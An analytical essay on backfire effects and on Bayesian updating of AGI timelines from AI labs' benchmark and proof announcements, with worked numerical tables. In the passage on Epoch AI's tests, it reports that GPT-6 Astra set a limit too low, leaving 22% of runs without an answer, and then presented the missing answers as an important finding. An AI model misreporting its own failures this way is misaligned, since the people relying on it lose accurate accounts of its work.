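*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) explains why such comparisons between groups can mislead. A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the false belief it is supposed to correct. Even if researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups may differ slightly in politics or background, especially in small samples, and that difference can look like a backfire effect. The paper recommends measuring everyone's beliefs before and after, and including a control group that does not receive the correction.

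Exclusions may have made the American groups less comparable. The study counted only participants who passed questions checking that they had read their material, and those who received the consensus message had an extra check to pass. The American groups appear to have ended up unequal in size. If each American who had not seen the message contributed four answers and each who had seen it contributed three, the total of 1,177 answers implies 202 people without the message and 123 with it. The same calculation for Australia gives 200 in each group. If impatient or hostile readers were more likely to fail the extra check, the Americans who remained in the message group may have differed from those in the control group before they read anything.

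Some common criticisms of backfire studies do not apply here. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of the backfire effects in their review came from single-question measures, which tend to be unreliable. Cook and Lewandowsky measured acceptance by averaging answers to five questions. Their main analysis also included free-market support as a continuous scale, so the result doesn't depend on a cutoff between strong and weak supporters.

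The result has found little support in later studies. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*) found no sign that free-market support changed the message's effect on Americans' acceptance of warming, although participants in that comparison also read a misleading article. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* concluded that such messages do not polarize people.

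Even if the reversal is real, a network that reproduces it might not describe how people reason. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* offers a different explanation of backfire effects, including this one. In its model, people want to express their true attitudes but also to avoid appearing extreme compared with others. Learning what others think can therefore change people's answers even if their private attitudes stay the same.

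The data probably also provide the least evidence about the most important number, which describes what people who accept human-caused warming but distrust climate scientists would expect those scientists to say. Cook and Lewandowsky expected few people to hold both views, which means that few answers bear directly on this number. The published table gives it as 0.04 for Americans and 0.94 for Australians, without a margin of error for either.

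Researchers could measure this directly by asking people who distrust climate scientists how likely those scientists would be to proclaim a consensus if humans were causing global warming, and how likely if humans were not.

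## How often people reverse in experiments

Cook and Lewandowsky questioned each person only once, whereas Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked each person about several levels of consensus. They surveyed 2,545 Americans, including a control group of 847 who received no other information. These participants imagined in turn that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level they rated their own belief from 0 to 100, along with the skill and bias of the scientists on each side.

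On average, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of consensus. But the estimated effect was negative for 26% of the control group, and 54% lowered their belief when the consensus rose from 97% to 99%. Reversal is common if these figures can be taken at face value.

### Real falls and noisy answers

People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and that variation easily hides small effects. Two extra points of consensus should raise belief by only about half a point, so nearly half of participants could report a fall just by answering a little carelessly.

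Random error alone could explain about as many reversals as the survey found. Suppose everyone's true belief rises by exactly the average amount, and random error with a standard deviation of 18 points is added, so about a third of the errors are larger than 18 points. About a quarter of people would then report a lower belief at 99% consensus than at 50%, roughly the same share as in the survey.

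| Change in consensus | True rise in belief (points) | Share reporting a fall, from noise alone | Share who reported a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 6.0 | 37% | 42% |
| 75% to 90% | 3.6 | 42% | 42% |
| 90% to 97% | 1.7 | 46% | 49% |
| 97% to 99% | 0.5 | 49% | 54% |

Noise alone would produce most of the reported falls even if nobody's true belief fell, but some participants probably did find a 99% consensus less convincing than a 97% one. The gap in the last row is large for a group of 847, and 18 points is a lot of error for answers given in one sitting. The 26% figure also comes from a statistical model that pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which makes it harder for noise to push an estimate below zero.

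But that isn't necessarily a reversal, because both messages might still raise a person's belief. Someone who starts at 50 might go up to 70 on hearing of a 97% consensus and to 68 on hearing of a 99% consensus, because she finds the higher figure slightly suspicious. Orchinik and colleagues acknowledge that most consensus experiments compare one message with a person's initial belief, and that their own results may not carry over.

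Their data suggest why some people's belief fell. Participants who thought less of the agreeing scientists' skill when the consensus was higher were also more likely to lower their belief in climate change. Age, education, income, politics and general trust in university scientists did not reliably predict these falls. Changes in how people saw the scientists explained 12% of the variation in belief changes, compared with 7% for the model based on demographics.

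We would expect this if some people take near-unanimity as a sign that scientists are copying one another. However, the comparison was biased against demographics. A person's age is the same at every level of consensus, so it cannot explain why her belief rose at one step and fell at the next. But her ratings of skill and belief could both dip because she was careless at that moment.

### Large tests of backfire effects

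Researchers can measure noise by asking some people the same question twice without telling them anything in between. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, did this with 21 false claims, including one that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated each claim and then rated it again three weeks later. About half read a correction after their first rating.

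Some people believed a claim more after reading a correction, but no claim showed more of these increases among people who had read the correction than among people who hadn't. The increases were most common for the claims that people rated least consistently when nobody corrected them, with a correlation between consistency and increases of −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Orchinik and colleagues had no comparable group that answered twice at the same level of consensus.

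Interest in backfire effects grew after 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections could strengthen political misperceptions. Most later tests have not found this effect. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reviews these tests, including a project by Wood and Porter that did not reproduce the effect across 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no backlash in three large survey experiments, even under conditions that should have favored it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used better measures than the original study of a leaflet-style list of vaccine myths and did not reproduce its backfire effect. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argued that other researchers and the media had exaggerated how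 general his finding was.

Results for consensus messages are similar. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had 10,527 participants, reading that 97% of climate scientists agree raised estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation and belief that humans cause climate change by about a tenth of one. People who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus *more* than others did, apparently because they had started with lower ones.

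On average, distrustful people moved their estimates of the consensus toward the 97% figure, but some could still have taken the figure as evidence against climate change. The study tested whether trust changed the message's effect on those estimates, but not whether it changed the effect on belief in climate change.

Averages can also hide a minority who reverse. If 90% of a group raise their belief by 3 points and 10% lower it by 7, the group's average goes up by 2. Researchers often look for these people by dividing the group by party or ideology, but this works only if those who reverse mostly belong to the same party. Orchinik and colleagues suggest that people may instead differ in what they infer about the source, regardless of party. Reversal is evidently too rare or too weak to show up in most large groups, but a few people with unusual beliefs about a source could still be reversing.

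Most of these experiments tested whether corrections backfire by threatening a person's worldview or by making a false claim more familiar. They weren't designed to find people who reverse because they distrust the source, and the corrections often cited reputable sources.

Velez and Liu found a backfire effect when the speaker was hostile. They asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against their position. On average, civil arguments never strengthened people's positions and sometimes weakened them. Abusive arguments strengthened people's positions in both experiments that used them. Abuse gives people grounds to distrust a speaker, but it also makes them angry. Velez and Liu also measured support for political positions rather than belief in factual claims.

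### When people have reason to distrust the source

Collins and colleagues showed that trust and belief affect each other in experiments that directly varied the source of a claim. In one experiment, 99 people, mostly recruited through a Swedish university, rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. For example, the claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a specialist nurse or a drug addict. A separate group of 131 people rated the source before and after learning what the source had claimed. The researchers then repeated both experiments online with 79 people in each.

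| What participants learned | What they rated | Average change, first version | Average change, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source was reliable | The claim | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| The source was unreliable | The claim | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| The claim was expected | The source | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| The claim was unexpected | The source | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last figure in the repeat was too uncertain to show whether unexpected claims lowered trust. In a further experiment with 416 people, a source made an expected or an unexpected claim and then a neutral claim on another subject. Participants rated the neutral claim 0.64 points lower when the source's first claim had been unexpected.

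Collins and colleagues interpret the second row of the table as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable. But participants first rated each claim without knowing who had made it, and they may have imagined a fairly trustworthy speaker. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.5 before anyone asserts it. An anonymous assertion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises that to 0.6. When she learns that the speaker knows nothing about the subject, she should return to 0.5. Her rating falls even though she has only disregarded the assertion, without treating it as evidence against the claim.

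A description such as "drug addict" also leaves participants to guess how often the source is wrong. It would be clearer to tell them that a source gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If a participant starts at 0.5 and the source says yes, her probability that the answer is yes should fall to 0.2 if she inverts the source's answer and stay at 0.5 if she ignores it.

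Some people explicitly infer the opposite of what they hear. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave 276 people short news reports about events such as a soccer player's absence from a match. In some versions, an official denied a cause that the report had not previously mentioned, such as a failed drug test. People in a pilot study had found the denials suspicious in two of the four stories and had mostly accepted them in the other two.

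When participants explained the events in their own words, the suspicious denials made them *more* likely to give the denied cause. After a government denied that a sports arena had caused its budget deficit, one participant wrote that "it is probably due to the sports arena". The other denials had no significant effect on these written answers. But on rating scales, the suspicious denials made no difference, while the others reduced belief in the denied cause. Suspicion depended on the story, so Prike and colleagues couldn't assign it at random, and other differences between the stories may have affected the results.

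A reader can reason this way without thinking that the official usually lies. Suppose the probability that a team chairman publicly denies a failed drug test is 0.5 if there was one, because reporters would be asking about it, and 0.1 if there wasn't, because the subject would rarely come up. His denial then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of a failed test.

### Distrust or motivated reasoning?

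People who reverse in an experiment may do so because they want to keep their existing opinion and look for reasons to reject whatever contradicts it, which psychologists call directional motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that the usual experiments cannot distinguish this from an honest judgment about the source.

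In one study, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been better at defending the opinion they wanted to keep, or they might equally have been trying to get the right answer but had little confidence in climate scientists.

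The same problem arises when people's beliefs move away from what a message argues. In another study, Republicans each read one of eight messages from a former congressman in favor of government action on climate change, and three of the messages reduced their support for it. The readers may have been thinking up counterarguments. Or they may have decided that the message was meant for people whose interests conflicted with theirs, and that the policy was therefore probably bad for them. Druckman and McGrath add that nearly all the evidence of backlash on climate change concerns policy preferences, which people may exaggerate in a survey to show which side they are on.

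Asking people how credible they found the message doesn't solve the problem. Druckman and McGrath hold that someone who wants to be accurate will judge new evidence independently of her existing belief about the issue. That is too strict when she is unsure how reliable the source is. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the same claim can leave an optimist trusting its source more than a skeptic does, even if both trusted it equally beforehand. If researchers ask about trust only after the message, skeptics will rate the source lower whether or not they are protecting an opinion.

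Bago, Rand and Pennycook make a similar point about party loyalty in *Reasoning about climate change*. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt human-caused climate change, so a Republican who rejects an argument for it may be relying on her prior beliefs about the climate rather than defending her party. The researchers measured both party and prior beliefs, and found only a moderate correlation between them. To limit deliberate reasoning, they made some participants judge arguments quickly while holding other information in memory. Participants who could think freely judged the arguments more in line with their prior beliefs about climate change, but not more in line with their party once the researchers took those beliefs into account. This counts against the idea that people use careful reasoning mainly to defend their party, though the researchers measured agreement with arguments,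 not changes in belief.

Experiments that change people's goals or their trust can be more informative. Druckman and McGrath describe one in which participants judged an energy law that either party might have endorsed. People normally opposed the law if the other party endorsed it, but the endorsements had no effect on people who had been told they would have to justify their view. If people were honestly inferring something about the law from the endorsement, they should have done so even with that instruction, so this looks like evidence of motivated reasoning. But the instruction may also have made people read the details of the law more closely, so they had less need to rely on endorsements.

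Orchinik and colleagues instead tried to change how much people trusted the scientists. Some participants read a paragraph about the long history of climate science before considering the levels of consensus. Reading it raised their ratings of the agreeing scientists' skill by about 2 points out of 100, and their belief in human-caused climate change by a similar amount. Opinions of a source therefore seem to affect belief, although a paragraph about the foundations of climate science might also persuade people directly.

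### What a decisive experiment would measure

To find out whether distrust causes reversals, researchers would need to ask participants about the source before they hear its statement. Each participant would estimate how probable the claim is, and how likely the source would be to make the statement if the claim were true and if it were false. After hearing the statement, the same participant would estimate the claim's probability again.

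Each participant's answers about the source give a likelihood ratio, which can be used to predict her new belief. Suppose a participant gives the claim a probability of 0.4, and thinks the source would make the statement with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. Her ratio is 0.67, so her belief should fall to 0.31. If it does, her distrust is enough to explain the change. If she had said 0.9 in both cases, her belief should have stayed at 0.4, so a fall to 0.31 would need another cause, such as noise or a wish to keep her opinion.

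A control group would answer twice without hearing the statement. Estimating how often a source misleads people may change how participants reason, so researchers could ask those questions a week earlier, which is when Velez and Liu measured people's initial attitudes in one experiment. They could also randomly assign participants to sources with different track records, to check that distrust itself causes any reversals.

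This would still not reveal how people came to distrust the source. Someone who decided years ago that climate scientists are dishonest because she disliked their conclusions would lower her belief exactly as her answers predict. Randomly varying what the source says would help identify people who only claim to distrust it. If the source in the example denied the claim, a participant who really considered it anti-reliable would have to become more confident in the claim, even if she wanted it to be false.

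## A lab's benchmark announcement worked through with numbers

A skeptic who says that a lab's good news makes him expect AGI later can check his reasoning by estimating how likely the announcement would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were far off. Few people have a ready figure for either probability, so it is easier to estimate both for each kind of lab he might be dealing with and then average across the kinds.

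### Three kinds of lab and three readers

Let H be the hypothesis that AGI is near, and the alternative that it is far. The report is a lab's announcement that its new model has set a record on a well-known test. OpenAI made several such claims when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

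Suppose a lab is one of three kinds, each with its own chance of making such an announcement:

| Kind of lab | Announces a record if AGI is near | Announces a record if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Honest but mistaken | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Promotional | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. An honest and competent lab announces only meaningful records, which it has much more often if AGI is near. An honest but mistaken lab believes its announcements, though its records come from testing flaws unrelated to AGI. A promotional lab announces whatever gets attention, and in the table I assume it does this more often when AGI is far off, perhaps because a lab on the verge of AGI needs publicity less. The kind of lab is independent of H.

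Three readers accept this table but disagree about which kind of lab they are dealing with. They also start with different beliefs about AGI.

| | Truster | Doubter of competence | Doubter of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the lab is honest and competent | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it is honest but mistaken | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability that it is promotional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
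| Probability of the announcement if AGI is near | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the announcement if AGI is far | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Belief that AGI is near, before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Belief that AGI is near, after | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The reader who doubts the lab's honesty gets 0.59 from 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6, and 0.74 from the same sum with the "far" probabilities.

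The two doubters both started at 0.20, and each thinks the lab probably isn't both honest and competent. One discounts the announcement and the other updates against it, mostly because they suspect different faults. If the doubter of competence kept his 0.2 for an honest and competent lab but moved 0.5 of his probability from "mistaken" to "promotional", his likelihood ratio would drop to 0.91 and he would update against the announcement too.

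If the truster and the person who doubts the lab's honesty swapped starting beliefs, the truster's belief would still rise, from 0.20 to 0.38, and the doubter's would still fall, from 0.70 to 0.65.

### How much suspicion a reversal takes

Write *c*, *m* and *p* for a reader's probabilities that the lab is honest and competent, honest but mistaken, and promotional. With the numbers above,

$$P(\text{report} \mid H) - P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } H) = 0.6c + 0m - 0.3p$$

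The report lowers belief in H when this difference is negative, that is, when *p* > 2*c*. A reader should lengthen their timeline only if they think the lab is more than twice as likely to be promotional as to be honest and competent. The reader who doubts the lab's honesty thinks it is seven times as likely, and the reader who doubts its competence thinks it is half as likely.

The probability that the lab is honest but mistaken doesn't affect whether the condition is met, but it does affect how much the reader's belief changes. Suppose a reader gives the three kinds of lab probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. She meets the condition, since 0.15 is three times 0.05, but her likelihood ratio is 0.97, so her belief falls only from 0.20 to 0.196.

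Even total distrust has a limited effect. Someone certain that the lab is promotional has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which lowers their probability that AGI is near from 0.20 to 0.14. Certainty that the lab is honest and competent would instead raise it to 0.64. A skeptic who says that one press release halved his odds of AGI being near must be assuming more extreme likelihoods than those in the table.

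The most disputable number in the table is 0.6, the chance that a promotional lab announces a record if AGI is near. The next table varies this number and keeps everything else the same, including the 0.9 chance that such a lab announces a record if AGI is far.

| Promotional lab announces if AGI is near | Doubter of honesty's ratio | His belief that AGI is near, after | Reversal requires *p* to exceed |
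|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.114 | *c* |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.166 | 2*c* |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.198 | 6*c* |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.213 | (no reversal possible) |

When promotional labs announce equally often in both cases, they are randomizers, and the reversal disappears for every reader. The reader who doubts the lab's honesty still thinks there is a 70% chance that it is promotional, but he should now shorten his timeline slightly. He should lengthen it only if the number is below about 0.81.

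So believing that the lab exaggerates gives a reader reason to expect AGI later only if the reader also believes the lab would have exaggerated noticeably less had it been close to AGI.

### A run of records

Labs announce records repeatedly, and a lab that is promotional in the spring is probably still promotional in the autumn, so a reader has to judge a lab's announcements together. Suppose that a lab has several occasions to announce a record and does so every time, and that the announcements are independent given the kind of lab and whether AGI is near.

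| Records announced in a row | Truster | Doubter of competence | Doubter of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The doubter of competence shortens his timeline after the first record, but by the fourth it is longer than when he started. At first he thought the lab was probably mistaken and gave only a one-in-ten chance that it was promotional. An honest and competent lab close to AGI would announce four records in a row with probability 0.24, while a promotional lab far from AGI would do so with probability 0.66, so he suspects promotion more as the run continues. Even the truster would end up slightly below 0.70 after eight records. This can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because an unreliable source there is no more likely to announce a record when AGI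 is far off than when it is close.

This result is fragile because it assumes that an honest, competent lab near AGI has a 30% chance of having nothing to announce each time. If such a lab always had a record to report, the person who doubts the lab's competence would be at 0.37 after four announcements, not 0.19. A lab close to AGI might well have a new record every time it released a model, since it would have dozens of tests to choose from.

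### From near and far to dates

To produce a timeline, we need to attach a date to "near". Suppose the probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.9 under the near hypothesis and 0.1 under the far hypothesis. A reader who believes the near hypothesis with probability *q* should then give AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which is 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

Calculating a median requires the rest of both distributions. Suppose that under the near hypothesis, AGI also has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and is certain to arrive by 2045. Suppose that under the far hypothesis, the chance is 5% by 2030, 30% by 2045 and 50% by 2055, and rises evenly between these dates.

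| | AGI by 2035, before | AGI by 2035, after | Median, before | Median, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Doubter of competence | 0.26 | 0.28 | 2049 | 2048 |
| Doubter of honesty | 0.26 | 0.23 | 2049 | 2050 |

The probability of AGI by 2035 rises by 12 percentage points for the truster and falls by 3 for the one who doubts the lab's honesty, but both medians move by only about a year. Someone who rounds their median to the nearest five years might not report any change.

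An announcement can change a forecast less when the two hypotheses differ less about dates. If the probability of AGI by 2035 were 0.6 under the near hypothesis and 0.3 under the far one, someone who doubts the lab's honesty would lower their estimate from 0.36 to 0.35.

This conversion also assumes that the announcement affects the date only by changing the probability of the near hypothesis. A record suggesting that AGI would arrive in 2028 rather than 2032 would change the near hypothesis itself.

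### Three steps from a score to a date

A reader who moves their AGI forecast earlier because of a record score assumes that the model got the score, that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and that this ability has some bearing on when AGI will arrive.

People often take all three steps at once. On the day of Astra's release, the newsletter Latent Space listed scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In the same paragraph, it reported the view of OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AGI is here.

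Distrust of a lab's honesty mainly affects the first step. A lab can mislead people with a real score. The software vendor MindStudio explains that Astra's 99.9% came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and that OpenAI's launch chart compared it with older models tested without that setup. MindStudio thinks the setup itself is defensible, since real products may work the same way, but the comparison favors Astra. Outsiders can settle doubts of this kind by running the test themselves, and readers can use the lower score that Constantin reported for ARC Prize's harness instead of OpenAI's.

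Doubts about competence mostly concern the second step. A common worry is contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the data the model learned from. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can really solve half of such questions. If 40 of them leaked into its training data and it remembers the answers, it will get those 40 right along with 30 of the other 60, for a score of 70%. A lab that doesn't know about the leak can report the 70% with complete honesty, and anyone who reruns the test will get the same figure. What it has wrong is the model's ability. (If the lab knows about the leak and announces the score anyway, it belongs with the promotional labs.)

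OpenAI seems to have made an honest mistake at this step in 2025. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, which quotes TechCrunch, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that others had already published, and he took the post down. GPT-5's answers were real, but they showed skill at searching the literature rather than at original mathematics. A reader who then assumed that OpenAI's next announcement about Erdős must be false would have been wrong, because seven months later another of its models disproved a conjecture Erdős had posed in 1946.

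The research group Epoch AI has looked at the second step more systematically. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report on eight benchmark reviews, listing one test as verified and three as flawed. The other four did not come with enough information for a verdict. The batch is small, and Epoch may not have picked the tests at random, but a reader takes a risk by assuming that a well-known test measures what its name suggests.

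Epoch also compares benchmark scores with performance at its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks that Epoch's staff do, and graded the models' work by the standard for employees. None of the six models met that standard.

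*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same tests, suggests three reasons why models that lead on benchmarks can fall short at real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI models could do rather than what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Labs sometimes train a model for the benchmark, much as schools prepare students for the SAT. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from a person. The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs could not produce an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models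 it was studying.

A combined index can also hide which abilities have improved. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but trailed Fable 164 to 167 on software engineering. The labs could each truthfully announce their own result, OpenAI its record in mathematics and Anthropic its lead in software engineering, and a reader who saw only one announcement would get a lopsided picture.

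Benchmarks can still be informative. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that job.

### Doubting that the ability matters

The third step, from the model's ability to a conclusion about AGI, depends little on the lab's honesty or its skill at testing. A reader can accept that the model got the score and has the ability, and still think that the ability is weak evidence about AGI. Epoch AI makes a limited version of this point about benchmarks built from paid work. Because their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, high scores would mean that people could delegate much more to AI, but not that it could take over whole professions. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize also cautioned that a near-perfect score on its test does not prove general intelligence.

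In the three-type model, doubt about the third step changes the numbers for the honest and competent lab. Suppose a reader thinks such a lab would announce a record with probability 0.7 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is far, because models can do well on this test long before AGI. The truster's ratio then drops from 2.5 to 1.07, and her belief rises only from 0.70 to 0.71.

The effect on the two doubters is odder. An honest and competent lab now adds only 0.1*c* to the difference between the two probabilities, while a promotional lab still subtracts 0.3*p*, so a reader should lower his belief if *p* is more than a third of *c*. The doubter of competence now meets this condition, with *p* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.2. His ratio is 0.98, and his belief falls from 0.20 to 0.197. Once he thinks the score means almost nothing, the announcement is mainly evidence about what kind of lab would make it.

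But doubt about the second or third step, however strong, cannot reverse the update by itself. If the test is contaminated or the ability is irrelevant, a record is about equally likely whether AGI is near or far, so the ratio is close to 1. The reversal still comes from promotional labs that announce more often when AGI is far off. A critic who says only that a benchmark is badly designed has given a reason to ignore the record, but no reason to think AGI is more distant.

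### Claims that anyone can check

Some announcements are much harder to distrust. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all be met at once. Under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist and blogger, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which grows more slowly than any true exponential.

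OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or who runs the check, so even a reader who thinks OpenAI lies constantly can download the files and run it himself.

Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that people still have to read the statement Lean checked, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still subexponential, which is enough for a refutation. Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that AI models, rather than a mechanical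 check, compared Anthropic's Lean proof with its printed one. That is a fair complaint about the printed paper, but it does not affect what Lean verified.

The three readers' opinions of the lab still matter here, but much less. Suppose a lab would have a proof like this with probability 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far, and that no lab announces a proof it doesn't have, because outsiders would find out at once. Honest labs publish every proof they have. Promotional labs withhold results as often as before, so they publish a proof they have with probability 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.9 if it is far.

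| | Likelihood ratio for a record score | Likelihood ratio for a checkable proof | Belief that AGI is near, after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.92 |
| Doubter of competence | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.55 |
| Doubter of honesty | 0.80 | 3.9 | 0.49 |

The person who doubts the lab's competence now has the same ratio as the person who trusts the lab, because Lean would have caught an honest mistake in the proof. The person who doubts the lab's honesty is as suspicious of its motives as before, but his belief that AGI is near more than doubles, because a promotional lab can choose whether to publish a proof but can't publish one it doesn't have. His update would reverse only if a proof were less than about 1.3 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far.

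He might believe that, since checking a proof settles only the first step. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation is a major result in theory, but it makes no real program faster. A reader who cares about AGI will be more interested that an AI found it, and can reasonably ask what this shows about other kinds of work.

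A lab's honesty also still matters when readers judge how it got its result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* noted that OpenAI first described the proof on a call with reporters, before publishing it, whereas two mathematicians working on related problems had already released proofs in checkable form. Until OpenAI published its proof, readers had only the company's word. Scientific American judged that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the result. But one of the two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning of the method he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this.

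Lean cannot resolve that dispute, because the proof would be equally valid whether the AI found the central idea unaided or completed a method people had already devised. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use labs' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also matters for AGI timelines, because an AI that found the central idea unaided would be stronger evidence that AGI is near. A proof checker also does not test whether an argument is new, so it would not have caught the mistake about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

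Selection is even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic reported that an employee asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a more modest result than the one requested. Readers know about the failures only because Anthropic disclosed them.

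How much this matters depends on how many problems a lab tries. If it names one problem in advance and solves it, with the same probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is 5. If it tries ten equally hard problems and announces one that it solved, without mentioning the rest, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because the probability of solving at least one is 0.999 if AGI is near and 0.65 if it is far. Lean would accept the proof in both cases, so a reader choosing between the two ratios has to decide whether to believe the lab about how many problems it tried.

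## Why an announcement might be more likely when AGI is far off

A reader who expects AGI later because of a lab's good news must think the lab was more likely to give that news if AGI is far off. In the three-type model, promotional labs behave this way only because the example assumes it. That assumption needs defending, since a lab making fast progress has more to announce than one that is stuck.

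The most natural argument for this claim is that labs use publicity to make up for slow progress, which is a reason to distrust them. Labs also publish their best results and leave out the rest, which can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate. Sometimes a lab announces less than people expected, which can lead even a reader who trusts it completely to expect AGI later.

### Publicity in place of progress

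AI labs compete for investors, customers and staff. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that high benchmark rankings help labs win customers and hire researchers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. A much better model can impress all these people on its own, but a lab without one might rely on an easy test or a flattering comparison.

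This explains why a lab would exaggerate, but exaggeration alone can't reverse an update. Suppose a lab has a genuine record this year with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is far. The lab announces every genuine record, and when it has none, it sometimes presents an ordinary result as a record.

| Chance of dressing up an ordinary result | Announcement if AGI is near | Announcement if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Share of genuine records a lab near AGI must keep quiet for a reversal |
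|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | More than 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.04 | More than 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any |

Exaggeration alone never brings the likelihood ratio for AGI being near below 1, however often the lab exaggerates. A reversal also requires the lab to withhold some genuine benchmark records if AGI is near but announce them if it is far off. The more a reader thinks labs exaggerate, the less withholding he has to assume to get a reversal.

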